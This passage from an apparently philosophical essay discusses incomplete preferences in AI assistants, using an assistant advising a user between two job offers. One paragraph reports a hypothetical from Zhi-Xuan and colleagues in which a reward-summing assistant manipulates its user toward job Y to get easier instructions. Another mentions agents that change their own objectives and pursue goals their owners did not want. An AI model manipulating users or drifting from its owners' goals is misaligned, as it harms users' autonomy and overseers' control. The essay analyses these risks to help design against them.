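Wang treats language models separately. A chatbot can tell the user that her choice is hard and explain why, but in Wang's view it is predicting text, not weighing her objectives. Wang also doesn't think we can find gaps by studying behaviour, because choices alone don't clearly distinguish a gap from indifference or uncertainty. This seems too strong for indifference, which we can rule out by repeating the choice with small improvements to one option. Uncertainty is harder to exclude, as Thompson sampling shows. An assistant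 that decides which job adverts its user sees will also affect her career whether or not it weighs anything in Wang's sense.

### Letting the designer decide

The designer could avoid all these difficulties by fixing the weight at 0.5 and having the assistant recommend Y. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), the preprint that prompted Gillen's exchange with Tan, argues that designers needn't do this. It denies that rationality requires complete preferences and gives two reasons why a designer might want to leave preferences incomplete.

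The first is faithfulness to the people the system serves. If they haven't formed a preference between two outcomes, a system with a complete ranking may still reliably push them towards one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of AI systems that steer people into certain careers because designers programmed the systems to treat those careers as best. If a million users bring the same two offers to an assistant with a weight of 0.5, it will steer all of them towards Y. An assistant that picks at random will steer about half of them towards each offer.

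As in the mule's case, a designer can produce the same split with complete preferences, here by giving half the assistants a weight above 4/7 and the other half a lower one. But a user whose assistant happened to favour money would then get advice favouring money every time, whether she asked about overtime, holidays or her next job.

The other reason is safety. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider an assistant that adds up its rewards over time, with each reward depending on its instructions at that time. This assistant has an incentive to manipulate its user into giving it easier instructions. It might recommend job Y, for instance, because people with more free time send it easier requests. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose extending Thornley's idea about run lengths. The assistant would have complete preferences among courses of events in which it receives the same instructions at the same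 times, and gaps between courses of events in which the instructions differ. It would then do each task well without reliably trying to change which tasks it got.

They don't claim that a safe assistant must have incomplete preferences, and they say it is still unclear how to build such preferences at scale. They accept fixed weights for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people usually know how to trade cost against quality or time against comfort. But a user choosing a career may have no such exchange rate.

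More broadly, they propose aligning AI systems with norms that suit their roles, such as the norms of a good assistant, instead of with preferences. Wang objects that these norms can conflict and produce hard choices. That is true, but a norm can still settle who should choose without settling which option is better. A good human assistant who couldn't tell which job her employer wanted would normally ask.

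### Picking, committing and drifting

Asking the user makes most sense if she can do something the assistant can't. The philosopher Ruth Chang thinks she can. On Chang's view, as Wang describes it, a choice is hard when the reasons the world gives us run out. The values on each side are in the same neighbourhood but have no exact exchange rate. A person can then commit herself to one option. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite Chang for the idea that an act of will, such as the intention to pursue a particular career, can itself be a reason to act.

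Committing to an option, unlike merely picking it, creates a preference for it. Suppose the user takes job Y, and the employer offering X then raises its pay slightly. If she chose Y by a coin toss, she still has no preference between the jobs and may switch. If she has committed herself to a life with more free time, she now prefers Y and can turn X down for that reason. By committing, she fills the gap herself, much as a designer's completion would have filled it.

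According to Wang, Chang thinks that arbitrary selection is never intrinsically permissible in cases of this kind, even when little is at stake. Wang disagrees and sees nothing wrong with tossing a coin to choose between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona. They agree that a coin toss would be out of place for the student in Jean-Paul Sartre's famous example, who had to choose between joining the Free French forces and looking after his mother.

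Wang also argues that AI agents can't resolve a hard choice as a person can. Resolving one, for Wang, requires the agent to change its own objectives through deliberation, so tossing a coin or dropping all but one of its reward models doesn't count. Some systems can modify their reward models to a limited extent, but people still design the higher-level process that controls these changes. Wang takes it as a fact about current technology that no AI agent can change its objectives as freely as people do, but doesn't claim to prove that none ever could.

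If an agent could do this, it might pursue goals that its owners didn't want, and they might find its decisions harder to explain. In the case of the two jobs, the assistant could also deliberate until it cared more about free time, but that wouldn't change the values of the user, who will have to live with job Y.

An assistant can settle the matter for her without meaning to. A nudge is a small change in how someone presents options that predictably affects what people choose, such as a cafeteria putting healthy food where customers will notice it first. In *Nudges and Incomplete Preferences*, Raskoff argues that a nudge can interfere with "formative autonomy" even if, as defenders of nudges say, people remain free to choose. People exercise formative autonomy when they fill a gap in their preferences for themselves, by working out how much each of their values matters or who they want to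 become.

Raskoff describes two ways this can happen to someone nudged into becoming a lawyer. She may drift into the career because it was the easiest path, without ever deciding she wanted it. Or she may drift and then adapt, coming to prefer the law only because she is now a lawyer. Raskoff thinks the second is arguably worse, because someone else has in effect given her the preference. Raskoff doesn't claim that every such nudge is wrong overall, and leaves open how anyone can settle incomplete preferences rationally.

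Chang needs an answer to that question. If the user has no more reason to commit to Y than to X, her commitment may look like a pick that she has decided to stand by. Even so, she is a better person to make that commitment than a designer who has never met her.

An assistant can hardly avoid nudging the user, since it has to mention one of the jobs first. Randomizing the order keeps it from pushing every user the same way, but each user still sees one order and may follow it. The assistant can reduce this effect by telling the user that the order is random and that its scores don't settle the choice.

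### Knowing when to ask

To say this truthfully, the assistant needs some way to recognise that its scores don't settle the choice. With a fixed weight of 0.5, it has only the half-point difference between Y and X, and the size of a difference is a poor guide. At that weight, a job that scores 10 for money and 1 for free time loses by a whole point to one that scores 3 and 10, yet it wins if the weight on money is 0.60. A job that scores 6 and 6 loses by only 0.05 to one that scores 6.1 and 6, but it loses at every weight in the range. An assistant with a range therefore asks the user about the first pair and not the second.

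The ends of the range matter less when the assistant uses them only to decide when to ask. If the designer makes the range too wide, the user gets an unnecessary question, and if she makes it too narrow, the assistant may recommend a career without telling the user that the choice was close. The designer can therefore use a wide range for careers and a narrow one for groceries without finding exactly where a preference becomes a gap.

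An assistant with complete preferences can also have a reason to ask the user, if it is unsure which weight she would want. If she replies that she can't decide either, an assistant that assumes she has a hidden weight, and whose average estimate of it is 0.5, will go back to recommending Y. An assistant with a gap in its preferences can instead accept that she may have no hidden weight.

The assistant also has to be careful about what it infers from her answer. Suppose she chooses X. If the assistant assumes that her preferences are complete, it will conclude that her weight on money is at least 4/7 and narrow its range to between 0.571 and 0.60. It will then recommend a job scoring 8 and 4 over one scoring 6 and 6.5 without asking her, although under its original range it would have asked. Wang points out that someone who makes a choice like hers may have preferred the option all along,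 picked it arbitrarily, or come to prefer it by thinking the matter over. If she picked X arbitrarily, the assistant should treat her decision as settling only this choice and keep its original range.

### When nobody can answer

Chang, quoted by Wang, recommends that in a hard choice "a machine should halt its processing and await human input". Wang replies that this is often impractical. A self-driving car may face many hard choices in a single journey, and handing each one to the driver would defeat the car's purpose and could be dangerous. Engineers currently choose the weights such cars put on safety, comfort and progress by trying them out in test scenarios. As Wang notes, nobody claims that these weights reflect a defensible ethical judgement about who should bear how much risk. Replacing them with a range of weights would show where that judgement is missing, but the car would still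 have to steer one way or the other.

Wang thinks that tossing a coin is fast, takes few resources and is perhaps fairer, but that it may partly release an agent from accountability, because the agent's choice no longer follows from its internal state. Wang adds that most philosophers doubt that AI agents can be accountable at all. In any case, the people who decided that the agent would toss a coin are still accountable for that decision.

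It is better for people to settle some choices beforehand. Wang describes a study in which researchers simulated hundreds of policies for allocating donated livers in the United States. They identified the policies that no other policy beat on every measure, and left the choice among them to policymakers. Once policymakers choose one, a formula ranks the patients whenever a liver arrives. Picking a new policy at random for each liver would leave the policies unranked, but a patient's chances would depend on which policy came up that day.

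The user with two job offers has no such reason to want a fixed rule. Suppose both offers expire at midnight while she is on a flight, and the assistant has her permission to accept one. If it thought of this before she left, it could have asked her, and she might have named a job or told it to toss a coin. If it didn't, the gap shows only that either job is acceptable. The assistant can toss a coin or use a weight of 0.5 that the designer supplied for emergencies, but she will have had no part in the decision either way.
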